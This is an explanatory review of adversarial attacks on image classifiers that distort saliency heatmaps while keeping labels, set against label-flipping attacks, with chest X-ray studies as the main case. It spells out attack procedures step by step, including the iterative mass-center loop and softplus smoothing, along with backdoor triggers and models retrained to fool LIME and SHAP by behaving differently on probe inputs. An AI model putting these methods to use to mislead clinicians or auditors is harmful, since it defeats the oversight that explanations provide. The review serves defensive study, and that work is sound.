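# Attacks that distort an AI's explanation but leave its label correct, compared with attacks that flip the label

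## What does each kind of attack change?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that alters the classifier's output. Most research on these attacks concerns the label. The altered image looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it incorrectly. Many classifiers now also provide an explanation, usually a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to the label, and an attacker can change the heatmap without changing the label. This matters in medicine because a clinician often sees both outputs and has to decide what to do with them.

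A patient with fluid around the right lung (pleural effusion) has a frontal chest X-ray. A classifier computes a score for the condition from the pixel values, and the screen shows "pleural effusion, 91%". The same X-ray appears beside the label under a coloured overlay, brightest at the base of the right lung. This overlay is a saliency map, which scores each part of the image by its importance to the model's output. Saporta, Gui and colleagues note in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that clinicians often receive such maps as an aid to diagnosis. The software computes the label and the map separately from the same pixels and model, so a change to the pixels may affect one more than the other.

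Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, attacked both predictions and saliency maps on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection from Stanford. According to a summary card for the study, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023), *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI*, they altered some images to change the prediction and others to change the saliency map. Two radiologists then read 270 pairs of X-rays and correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time, so specialists can't be relied on to spot these alterations.

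### The classifier and the perturbation

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, here a grid of pixel values, and returns a score for each possible label. Developers fit it to a training set of labeled images. The predicted label is the one with the highest score, and the margin is the gap between that score and the second-highest. If a patient can have several findings, the model scores each separately and reports those that pass a cut-off.

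An adversarial perturbation is a set of small numbers that the attacker adds to the pixels of x to produce a near-copy, x′. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) gives this limit as ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no pixel may change by more than ε. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and ε is 2, the attacker may alter every pixel in the X-ray, but none by more than two grey levels.

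A label-flipping attack looks within that budget for an x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f(x) now stands for the predicted label. An explanation-only attack also involves g(f, x), the explanation of the model's output on x. The attacker looks for an x′ with the same label, f(x′) = f(x), but an explanation g(f, x′) that is very different from g(f, x). Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani and colleagues with the first attack of this type. It repeatedly computes which direction of change at each pixel would alter the explanation most and moves every pixel a small step that way, while staying within the budget and keeping the predicted label the same.

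Definitions of an unchanged prediction differ in strictness. Ghorbani and colleagues require that the predicted class not change, while Baniecki and Biecek's general formula requires a similar prediction, f(x′) ≈ f(x). If an attack leaves the label "pleural effusion" in place but lowers its probability from 91% to 55%, the class is the same, but a radiologist who reads the percentage has good reason to notice. A claim that an attack left the prediction unchanged should therefore include the probabilities before and after.

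### The explanations a clinician may see

A gradient map, the simplest saliency map, records for each pixel how fast a label's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. *Weak Localization of Radiographic Manifestations in Pulmonary Tuberculosis from Chest X-ray* writes this as ∂S/∂I, the derivative of the label's score S with respect to the image I. According to the same review, very small changes to an image can make the map highlight entirely different pixels without changing the prediction.

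*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) describes the other common methods for radiologists. Grad-CAM follows gradients from the predicted label back only as far as the network's final convolutional layer, which has a rough spatial layout, so the resulting map is coarse and blob-like. LIME divides the image into patches, hides different selections of them, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses game theory to divide the prediction among the features, based on estimates of how much each one adds across many combinations of the others. LIME and SHAP also work on tables of clinical data, where a feature might be age or a laboratory value and the explanation is a ranked list of scores.

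These methods define importance differently, so they can disagree about the same X-ray even when nobody has tampered with it. Durak and colleagues also distinguish plausibility, which is agreement with what a clinician would expect, from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. A classifier for pneumothorax (air around the lung), for example, may respond to the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. A heatmap over the drain would then be faithful but implausible. If the heatmap covered the lung instead, it would look plausible, and the clinician could not tell from looking at it that it was unfaithful.

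Explanation distortion is the difference between the explanations before and after an attack. Structural similarity (SSIM), one way to measure it, compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two explanation maps and equals 1 when they are identical. Another measure counts how many of the top-ranked features or pixels remain top-ranked after the attack. A third treats each map as a list of numbers and computes a distance between the two lists. None of these methods measures how good the original map was. If an attack moved the highlight from the chest drain to the collapsed lung, the distortion would be large, but the new map would look better to a radiologist.

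### Four possible outcomes

With two outputs, each of which either stays or changes, a perturbed image can end up in one of four states.

| | Explanation kept | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Label kept | No effect: slight noise gets into an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, the screen still shows "pneumonia", and the heatmap still covers the same patch of lung. | Explanation-only attack: a CT scan keeps the label "malignant", but the highlighted region moves and the radiologist plans the biopsy in the wrong place. |
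| Label flipped | Explanation-preserving flip: the label on a photograph of a melanoma goes from "malignant" to "benign" while the heatmap stays on the same dark spot. | Label-flipping attack that moves the explanation too: "pleural effusion" becomes "enlarged heart", and the heatmap moves from the base of the lung to the heart. |

The biopsy example comes from *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of security problems in explainable AI by Pachl, Langer and colleagues. In this example, the explanation matters even when the diagnosis is correct, because the doctor needs to know where the tumour is as well as whether there is one.

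"Label-flipping attack" covers the whole lower row, because an attacker who only wants a wrong label doesn't care whether the heatmap changes. Flipping the label while preserving the explanation is harder, because the attacker also has to keep the heatmap close to the original. Unlike a label, a heatmap can change by degrees, so which column an attack belongs in depends on the SSIM value or overlap chosen as the threshold below which the heatmap counts as changed.

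Chest X-rays also complicate the rows, because one image can have several labels. The Radiological Society of North America's catalogue entry *CheXpert chest radiograph dataset* (2019) lists five findings that Zhang and colleagues' models classify, each with its own label: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. An attack on the heatmap for cardiomegaly could keep that label and flip the one for edema, so "label kept" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies which labels.

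### The predicted label and the correct label

The condition f(x′) = f(x) requires the model's label to be the same before and after the attack. It doesn't include the patient's actual state, usually written y, so the preserved label can be wrong. For example, if the classifier labels a healthy lung "pneumonia" and the attacker distorts the heatmap without changing that label, the attack still meets the condition.

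Suppose a classifier correctly labels 850 of the 1,000 X-rays in a test set, and an attacker distorts the explanation for all 1,000 without changing any predicted label. All 1,000 attacks are label-preserving, but only 850 are correct-label-preserving, which is the stronger condition f(x′) = f(x) = y. The other 150 X-rays were already misclassified, and a strange heatmap might help those patients if it led a doctor to doubt the label.

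An attacker doesn't need the reference label to preserve a model's prediction, so a report that an attack "leaves the prediction intact" doesn't show that explanations are fragile on correct diagnoses. To show that, a researcher has to use the reference labels to exclude the images the model got wrong, then report results on the rest. To show that explanations are easier to distort on correctly classified images, the researcher has to measure distortion separately on correctly and incorrectly classified images, with the same limit on perturbation size.

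The reference labels in some of the most popular datasets are unreliable. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* describes how CheXpert's labels came from a rule-based program that searched radiology reports for mentions of each finding. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, three physicians each checked 100 CheXpert images and rated 65%, 77% and 61% of the labels accurate. A radiologist who checked 200 images twice rated 81% accurate the first time and 77% the second, but the two readings agreed on only 56% of the images. These samples are small and the readers' ratings varied, but a study that sorts CheXpert images into "correctly classified" and "misclassified" probably puts a fair number in the wrong group.

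A heatmap that an attack leaves unchanged may have been wrong from the start. Durak and colleagues cite a mammography study in which, without any attack, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the expert-marked lesion in only 41% of cases.

### What the person sees, and what the person knows

Whether an attack has succeeded depends on who is watching. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) built a framework around this point in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*. They observe that the usual definition of an adversarial example involves a human judge only for the input, because the altered image must look unchanged. But explainable models are meant to produce output that people read, so they work out what an attacker has to achieve depending on how much the person sees.

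If the person sees only the image, a wrong label is enough for the attack to succeed. The same is true where nobody has time to review the output, as in Vadillo and colleagues' examples of self-driving cars and mass content filtering. If the person also sees the label, a crude flip may fail. A radiologist who reads "no finding" over an X-ray with an obvious effusion can overrule the software if she notices in time.

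When the model's label is visible, an attacker can also use what Vadillo and colleagues call human error confirmation. If a radiologist misreads a difficult scan that the model classifies correctly, the attacker flips the model's label to match her mistake. This removes a disagreement that might have prompted her to look again, whereas an ordinary label-flipping attack creates such a disagreement.

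When the explanation is visible as well, the framework divides according to whether the label is correct and whether the explanation fits it:

- The label is correct and the explanation is not the one a competent person would give. Here Vadillo and colleagues include the subtler case of an explanation that cites real but secondary evidence. The patient does have the disease, the stated reason for the diagnosis is off, and the treatment follows the stated reason.
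- The label is wrong and the explanation supports the wrong label. They regard this as the most direct extension of the classic adversarial example, since the explanation now argues for the error.
- The label is wrong and the explanation fits neither the wrong label nor the right one. They think this the hardest to get past a human reader, because nothing matches.
- The label is wrong and the explanation still fits the correct label. A careful reader may see the contradiction, unless the attacker finds an explanation ambiguous enough to suit both labels.

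Their condition for the explanation-only case is f(x) = y, which requires the predicted label to be correct. This is stronger than Baniecki and Biecek's formula, which requires only that the prediction stay about the same. Both surveys cite Ghorbani and colleagues' attack as an example, which shows how easily the two claims can be confused.

Which of these attacks are realistic depends on the reader's expertise. Vadillo and colleagues argue that any of them can work against someone with no knowledge of the task. For a reader with medium expertise, such as someone who can't diagnose a skin lesion but knows that the dark spots matter, the explanation has to agree with the visible features of the image or with the label. They think a highly expert reader will notice a wrong label or a wrong explanation, so the attacker has to rely on ambiguous cases, such as a scan with two abnormalities where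 the heatmap emphasises the lesser one. They list complex medical diagnosis under medium expertise. They also include medical diagnosis among the tasks where the explanation can matter more than the label, because the reason a patient is at high risk determines what to do about it.

The framework by Vadillo and colleagues describes what is possible, and they tested none of it on people. They grant that expertise is hard to quantify. The weakest step is the assumption that experts notice wrong outputs "by definition". A radiologist's expertise protects her better against wrong labels than against wrong explanations. She knows where the effusion is but not which pixels the model used, so when the heatmap lands on a chest drain, she can't tell whether an attack distorted it or it accurately shows what a badly trained model relied on.

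A user's response involves both trust, which is her stated confidence in the system, and reliance, which is whether she follows its advice. A doctor who tells an interviewer that she doubts the software but accepts nine of its ten suggestions has low trust and high reliance, so a survey of attitudes can't replace a record of decisions.

### Attacks on the input and attacks on the model

So far the attacker has changed one image but not the classifier. Baniecki and Biecek classify attacks on explanations mainly by what the attacker changes: the data, the model, or both. Changes to the data include perturbing an X-ray and altering the reference data that some methods use to compute explanations. In one of their examples, a model predicts the risk of a heart attack, and the attacker makes a patient's sex appear to matter more or less than it does by altering three other features in the data.

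In model manipulation, the attacker retrains the classifier so that, on every image, its explanations change but its predictions stay much the same. The attacker doesn't need to alter any X-rays. A hospital that checked only the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally until an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner. *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline* applies this technique to COVID-19 X-rays, using trigger patches and retraining on poisoned data. The backdoors in Baniecki and Biecek's list produce the same combinations of changes to label and explanation as attacks on a single image. One version keeps the label and changes the explanation. A "red-herring" attack changes both, using the new explanation to conceal the label change.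 A "full disguise" attack flips the label but shows the original explanation.

The routes differ in how many cases they affect. A perturbation affects one image, a backdoor affects the images that carry the trigger, and a manipulated model affects every patient. The routes differ less in the access they require. Pachl and colleagues, whose review covers work up to March 2024, found that most attacks on explanations assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method. Even to perturb a single image, an attacker typically needs the model's parameters to compute the gradients, which suggests that attackers are more likely to be developers or insiders than outsiders. Baniecki and Biecek list exceptions in which the attacker uses a genetic algorithm to find altered images by trial and error, without access to the model's internals.

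## How can the explanation move while the label stays put?

An attacker can use almost the same program to flip the label or distort the heatmap. But the two attacks increase different quantities, so they exploit different properties of the classifier.

### Two optimisation problems

Let δ be the perturbation, so that the altered image is x′ = x + δ. The label-flipping attacker maximises the classification loss, which grows as the model gives the original label less probability. The explanation-only attacker maximises the explanation distortion, D.

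| | Label-flipping attack | Explanation-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | loss(x + δ) for the original label | D(g(f, x), g(f, x + δ)) |
| Budget | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε |
| Condition on the label | none; the attack succeeds once f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) | f(x + δ) = f(x) |

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, set out the explanation-only problem in this form. The condition on the label restricts the attacker, who has to discard any perturbation that distorts the map but also flips the label. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, found that keeping the input and the predictions nearly unchanged does make the attack harder. The formulas therefore give the attacker no advantage, so if explanations are easier to attack than labels, the reason must be the shape of the classifier's score.

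Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used a different formula. They chose a target map t in advance, such as the heatmap of another image, and minimised

‖g(f, x′) − t‖² + γ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

where p is the model's full list of outputs, one per class, and γ sets how much a change in them counts against the attacker. This holds the prediction more tightly than Ghorbani and colleagues' condition does, because any drift in any output adds to the penalty. The formula has no ε, so Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards that the altered images still closely resembled the originals.

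### One iteration, step by step

Take the chest X-ray with the pleural effusion, whose heatmap is brightest at the base of the right lung, and suppose that the attacker wants to move the bright area as far as possible. Ghorbani and colleagues call this the mass-center attack. One iteration goes like this:

1. Compute the heatmap for the current version of the image, and divide each pixel's score by the total so that only relative importance counts.
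2. Find the heatmap's centre of mass and measure how far it is from the original one. That distance is D.
3. Work out for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase D, and move the pixel one small step in that direction.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Check that the label is still "pleural effusion".

Ghorbani and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 and ran 300 iterations. With ε = 8, a pixel that always moves the same way reaches its limit after 16 iterations, so most of the run is used to try new combinations of changes within that limit. The program keeps every version of the image and, at the end, returns the most distorted one that still has the original label, so the label check doesn't affect the search itself.

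An attacker who wants to flip the label can use the same loop, with the loss in place of D. This requires only the first derivatives of the model's output, which measure how fast the output changes with each pixel. A gradient map already consists of first derivatives, so predicting how the map will change requires second derivatives.

### The first experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues sampled 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. A pretrained network had classified all of them correctly. The researchers attacked gradient maps and two related methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at many points between a reference image and the real one. DeepLIFT passes importance scores backwards through the network according to how far each unit's activity differs from its activity on the reference image.

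Besides the mass-center attack, they tried a top-k attack and a targeted attack. The top-k attack lowers the importance of the k pixels that originally ranked highest, and the targeted attack raises the importance of a region the attacker chooses. In one example of the targeted attack, the label stayed "trailer truck" while the heatmap moved to a cloud above the truck.

The predicted label stayed the same in all the images, but the selection rule at the end of the program is meant to ensure that. The model's confidence didn't change significantly either, which is more informative because nothing in the procedure required it.

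The baseline attack shifted each pixel up or down by ε at random. With ε = 8, this noise left an average of less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000 for all three explanation methods. The deliberate attacks were far more effective, and integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

The baseline figure also has to be read with caution, because overlap can overstate how much a heatmap has visibly changed. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the heatmaps. If a pixel drops out of the top 1,000 and its neighbour replaces it, the overlap falls but a reader sees the same bright patch. The researchers found that how far the centre of mass moved tracked visible change better than either the overlap or the correlation between the two rankings.

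The attack also worked on influence functions, a different kind of explanation that lists the training images that most affected a prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues tested them on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers. After a perturbation with ε = 8, an average of only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five. In one case, the network became more confident in correctly labeling a sunflower, but the images listed in support were now mostly pink and red roses.

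All 512 photographs were correctly classified, so the experiment shows that explanations can be fragile even when the label is correct, but it included no misclassified images for comparison.

### A steady score with a turning slope

The label depends on which score is largest, while a gradient map depends on the slope of the winning score. That slope can change direction sharply while the score itself barely changes, just as a gravel road can be level overall even though each stone tilts a different way.

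A model with two features is enough to see this. Let f stand for the score itself:

f = 3 + 0.01 sin(100x₁) + 0.1x₂

The label is positive when f is above 0. The sine term is a very fine ripple in the direction of x₁, never higher than 0.01, and the last term is a gentle, steady slope in the direction of x₂. The gradient is

(∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂) = (cos(100x₁), 0.1)

At the point (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 0.1), so feature 1 has 1/1.1, or 91%, of the importance. Increasing x₁ by 0.0157 reaches the top of the ripple, where the score is flat in the x₁ direction. The gradient there is (0, 0.1), so feature 1 has 0% of the importance. The score rises from 3.00 to 3.01.

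To flip the label, an attacker has to bring the score below 0. Changing feature 1 can lower the score by at most 0.01, so x₂ has to move by about 30, roughly 1,900 times the change that took feature 1 from 91% to zero. An attacker limited to changing each feature by 0.0157 can reverse the ranking of the two features but can lower the score only to about 2.99.

The numbers were chosen to make the contrast stark, and much of that contrast comes from the large margin. If the 3 is replaced with 0.005, moving x₁ by 0.0157 in the other direction gives a score of −0.005, so a step of the same size both flips the label and reduces feature 1's importance to zero. Explanations are easier to attack than labels only where the margin is large compared with the ripples.

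Both maps correctly show the slope at their own points. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that the saliency method works as it should on both images and that the fragility lies in the network.

In this example, the map after the attack is arguably the better guide, because feature 2 controls the score over any sizeable range, while feature 1 can never shift it by more than 0.01 from its middle value. Explanation distortion would still show a complete reversal.

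### Why second derivatives matter

For a small perturbation, Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in a gradient map as

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where S is the score of the predicted label and H is the Hessian, the table of its second derivatives. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so H is zero and its gradient map can't be attacked. The more sharply the score bends, the further a small δ can move the map.

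In the two-feature example, the only nonzero second derivative is −100 sin(100x₁). Its magnitude reaches 100 at the top of the ripple but is zero at (0, 0). A gradient-based attacker who started there would find no useful direction, even though a complete reversal is 0.0157 away. Starting slightly to one side solves the problem, because at x₁ = 0.001 the second derivative is already about −10.

Images are also harder to defend because they have so many pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a simple network, S = q(w·x), that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a curved function q. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the relative change in the gradient is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weights are equal in size and the weight vector has a fixed length, that sum grows with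 the square root of the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, which gives a factor of nearly 390. Ghorbani and colleagues also found the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset harder to attack than ImageNet photographs, as expected from this analysis.

However, an attack can't distort this simple network's heatmap while leaving its label correct. The network's gradient is always a multiple of w, so every pixel's importance grows or shrinks by the same factor. Step 1 of the loop then divides by the total, which leaves the heatmap unchanged. The perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the score fastest, so an attack on the explanation would push the input towards a new label as well.

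For the bright area to move, the network needs at least two internal units whose contributions can change relative to each other. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse such a two-layer network, assuming that the units' weights are perpendicular. The score changes fastest in a direction that depends on the first derivative of each unit's response, while the direction for the map depends on the second derivative. For most common response functions these directions differ, so an attacker can change the map a lot without changing the score as much. They measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that fragile explanations and fragile predictions can be separate weaknesses of the same network.

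### Curvature times distance

Ghorbani and colleagues mostly made explanations differ from the originals. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can also choose what the new explanation looks like. In their best-known example, a photograph of a dog keeps its label while its heatmap shows the outline of a cat. In another, the heatmap spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

They tested six explanation methods, including gradient maps and integrated gradients, on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images each, using a network called VGG-16. No image's classification changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. A hospital screen that showed "91%" before such an attack would typically show 91% or very close to it afterwards. Three other network designs gave similar results.

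Their explanation for this is geometric. All the images that get exactly the same score form a surface, in the way that all points at the same altitude form a contour line on a walking map. The gradient at each point is perpendicular to the surface. An attacker who moves along the surface leaves the score exactly as it was, but wherever the surface bends, the gradient turns with it. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

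‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λmax| · d(p, p₀)

Here p₀ and p are the images before and after the attack, and d is the distance between them along the surface. The gradient map scaled to length 1 is h, and λmax is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood. So the explanation can change by at most λmax times d.

In the two-feature example, moving x₁ by 0.0157 raised the score by 0.01. The attacker can cancel that by lowering x₂ by 0.1, which returns the score to exactly 3.00 and keeps feature 1 at 0%. The path along the surface is about 0.10 long and the curvature reaches 1,000, so the theorem limits the change in the map to about 100. The actual change is about 1.3, and two maps of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the bound is true but not useful here. It becomes informative when the curvature is low, because then it guarantees that no small step along the surface can change the map much.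 High curvature doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed.

The theorem also covers less than the experiments. It applies to gradient maps on smooth networks, but three of the six methods Dombrowski and colleagues attacked use modified rules to send importance backwards through the network. Based on their experiments, they expected a similar result to hold for these three methods, but they left the proof to future work.

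Chen and colleagues add that if readers look mainly at the top few features, the explanation's stability depends on how far those features lead the rest, as well as on curvature. A pixel that is barely in the top 50 can drop out after a small change in the gradient's direction, while one with a large lead may stay in even where the score curves sharply. In their example of two altered heatmaps of one image, the one closer to the original by ordinary distance kept only 36% of the top 50 pixels, while the one further away kept 92%. An attacker who tries to maximise distance may therefore miss the change that a person would notice most.

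### Why ReLU networks have to be smoothed first

Many image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. This makes the network's score piecewise linear, with a gradient that stays constant within each linear region and jumps at the boundary between two regions.

Heatmaps from these networks are therefore no safer than others, since a tiny step across an edge can change them abruptly. But the attacker has trouble finding the edge. Step 3 of the loop computes how the map responds to a very small change in each pixel. This response is a second derivative, and inside a facet it is always zero.

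Both teams solved this by attacking a smoothed copy of the network. They replaced each ReLU with softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), which is nearly the same shape but has a rounded corner. At the corner, ReLU gives 0, while softplus gives 0.069 when β is 10 and 0.0069 when β is 100. The rounded corner has a nonzero second derivative, so the attacker can detect the change in slope before reaching the corner. Both teams then tested the perturbed image on the original ReLU network, and the attack still worked.

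Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results by raising β from 10 to 100 during the run, so that the search began on a smoothed version of the network and ended on one close to the real network.

Researchers who want to protect explanations run into the same zero second derivative. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) avoids this problem with a formula that computes the Hessian of a ReLU network directly. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that softplus is useful in defence too, because networks that use it with a low β have steadier explanations.

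### Explanations that sample around the input

This account doesn't apply to LIME and SHAP, because they use many altered copies of the input rather than the slope at a single point. A ripple only 0.01 high has little effect on an explanation computed from samples spread over a much wider area.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a version of LIME for continuous features. It draws samples from a bell curve of width σ around the input and fits a linear model to the outputs. They proved that, with enough samples, the result is the average gradient over that bell curve. They also proved a limit on how fast the explanation can change as the input moves, which depends on the largest gradient and on σ, but not on curvature.

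In the two-feature example, averaging changes the weight of x₁ from cos(100x₁) to cos(100x₁) · e^(−5000σ²). With σ = 0.05, this is nearly zero at every point, so feature 2 has all the importance before and after the attack. With σ = 0.005, the samples stay on one side of a single ripple, so averaging no longer protects the explanation. Feature 1 has about 90% of the importance at (0, 0) and 0% after the same small move.

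The meaning of the explanation therefore depends partly on the width of the neighbourhood. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this width among five mathematical choices that define such methods and that users rarely see.

This result doesn't carry over directly to the version of LIME that a radiologist might use. Standard LIME for images hides patches rather than adding small amounts of noise to each pixel, and it uses a limited number of samples, so its output can vary between runs even without an attacker. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) derives related stability guarantees for SHAP and several other methods. These guarantees depend on how smoothly the model's output changes around the input.

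Sampling also hinders the attacker more directly. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) notes that most explanation methods aren't differentiable from end to end, so an attacker can't simply follow a gradient. But some attacks don't need one. In *eXIAA*, Pesce and Wei (2025) altered ImageNet pictures in a single step, using only the model's predictions and explanations, not its weights. They report large changes in gradient maps, integrated gradients and a SHAP variant based on DeepLIFT, while the predicted probabilities stayed intact. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes a partial-access attack on the explanations of vision-language models, which process images and text together, and cites earlier attacks of that sort on LIME and SHAP in cybersecurity. Explanations are easy to attack when curvature is high, but attacks don't require it.

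Grad-CAM uses gradients but stops at the last convolutional layer, so it falls somewhere in between. Neither Ghorbani and colleagues nor Dombrowski and colleagues tested it, so their figures can't be applied to the coarse heatmaps that often accompany medical classifiers.

### Changing the model instead of the image

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three ImageNet classifiers with an extra penalty that pulled their heatmaps towards a fixed region such as the image border. By their own threshold, this worked on Grad-CAM for 82% to 97% of validation images, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. A harder version, which tried to swap the heatmaps for an elephant and a fire engine, largely failed on one of the three networks. Heo and colleagues also tested whether retraining had changed what one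 of the models relied on. Perturbing the regions marked by the original heatmap hurt the original and manipulated models about equally, so the explanation had changed far more than the reasoning behind the label. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) extends the technique with a new training target for misleading maps. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, which look different enough from real data that a second classifier can learn to recognise them. They built a model that judged real defendants in a Florida criminal-justice dataset purely by race, but switched to an irrelevant feature whenever it detected an artificial input. LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of them. The model still gave real defendants the same race-based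 predictions 100% of the time when built to fool LIME, and 91% of the time when built to fool SHAP.

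## What did experiments find when they compared the two attacks?

Zhang and colleagues attacked the label and the heatmap separately, using the same chest X-rays, networks and saliency methods for both attacks. Their study is the closest to a direct comparison in medical imaging, because most other experiments test only attacks on the explanation or rely on a few example images.

### Both attacks on the same chest X-rays

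The researchers trained two common image networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, to detect the five CheXpert findings. They used 191,229 frontal X-rays but kept only 202 of them for testing. They also chose seven saliency methods, including gradient maps, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

One experiment changed the model's answer about a finding from present to absent, or the reverse, while the optimisation kept the heatmap close to the original. The other kept the answer the same and pulled the heatmap towards an arbitrary target, a square in the top right corner.

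They measured the damage to the predictions by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with the finding higher than a random one without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and always ranking the pair backwards gives 0. They measured how similar the heatmaps were with SSIM, which is 1 when two maps are identical. The table gives the range across both networks and all seven methods, with each result averaged over the five findings.

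| | Label flipped, heatmap held | Label held, heatmap moved |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before the attack | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AUC after the attack | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.88 |
| SSIM between the original and new heatmaps | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.32 to 0.54 |

Zhang and colleagues give 0.51 in their text as the upper limit for the bottom right cell, but their results include 0.53 and 0.54 for a method that multiplies the gradient by the image. The columns differ greatly either way. This difference is more informative than any single SSIM value, because two heatmaps that are dark over most of the image match in the dark areas, which raises their SSIM even if their bright areas are far apart.

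On one X-ray, the label-flipping attack lowered DenseNet-121's predicted probability of atelectasis from 67.1% to 2%, while the heatmaps stayed similar, with an SSIM above 0.76. A radiologist who used the heatmap to check the label would have seen nothing unusual.

An AUC near 0 means the attack reversed the model's ranking, which is worse than reducing it to guesswork. Exactly reversing the original ranking would turn 0.88 into 0.12. The attack went below that, which suggests it pushed predictions away from the reference labels instead of reversing the model's original predictions. If so, an X-ray that the model had already misclassified stayed misclassified.

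The unchanged AUC in the other experiment is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores and would stay at 0.88 even if every probability fell by half. In Zhang and colleagues' example, though, the probability of atelectasis stayed close to its original 58.1%. The test set also included X-rays that the model got wrong, so these figures can't show whether correct inputs are easier targets.

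The label attack in this study flipped the label while preserving the explanation, so the result shows that a heatmap can fail to reveal a flipped label if the attacker deliberately preserves the heatmap. The experiment didn't test how far the heatmap would move in an ordinary label-flipping attack. The results also don't rank the two attacks by difficulty, because both succeeded and the main tables give no perturbation budget at which either began to fail.

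Under the explanation-only attack, Grad-CAM's SSIM to the original was 0.32 on both networks, the lowest of the seven methods. Grad-CAM was also the hardest to shape. Its similarity to the target square reached only 0.65, while gradient maps reached 0.88 and 0.94. A coarse heatmap apparently makes it harder for an attacker to draw a precise pattern, but no harder to move the highlight off the right place.

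Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons of two or three kinds of heatmap to catch such attacks, because several methods can agree with each other without any of them reflecting the prediction. They also repeated both experiments on 7,022 brain MRI images, using a ResNet-50 network, and report similar conclusions.

### A correlation between predictions and heatmaps

Zhang and colleagues proposed the prediction–saliency correlation (PSC), a single number for how well a heatmap follows the model's output. For each image, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the attack changed the prediction and how much it changed the heatmap. This divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. PSC is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of changes, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

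PSC is based on the idea that a trustworthy heatmap should change a lot when the prediction changes a lot, and stay the same when the prediction does. Zhang and colleagues count a PSC above 0.5 as high. No method scored above 0.26 when the attack flipped labels, or above 0.13 when it changed heatmaps.

These values are harder to interpret than the SSIM figures. In the flip experiment, the attacker kept the heatmaps from changing, so a successful attack should produce a low correlation. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the changes. Suppose an attack changes the predictions for three X-rays by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 and their heatmaps by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The PSC would be a perfect 1, even though the predictions barely changed and the heatmaps changed a great deal.

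Similarly, with DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM had the highest PSC of the seven methods under the explanation-only attack (0.13) and the lowest SSIM (0.32). Choosing a saliency method by PSC alone would have meant choosing the one whose heatmap changed most.

### The vendor's prototype

A company gave the researchers a prototype for reading chest X-rays without revealing its architecture or parameters. Since they couldn't compute its gradients, they attacked three models of their own and fed the altered X-rays to the prototype, which produced its own heatmaps. This approach works to the extent that different networks share weaknesses.

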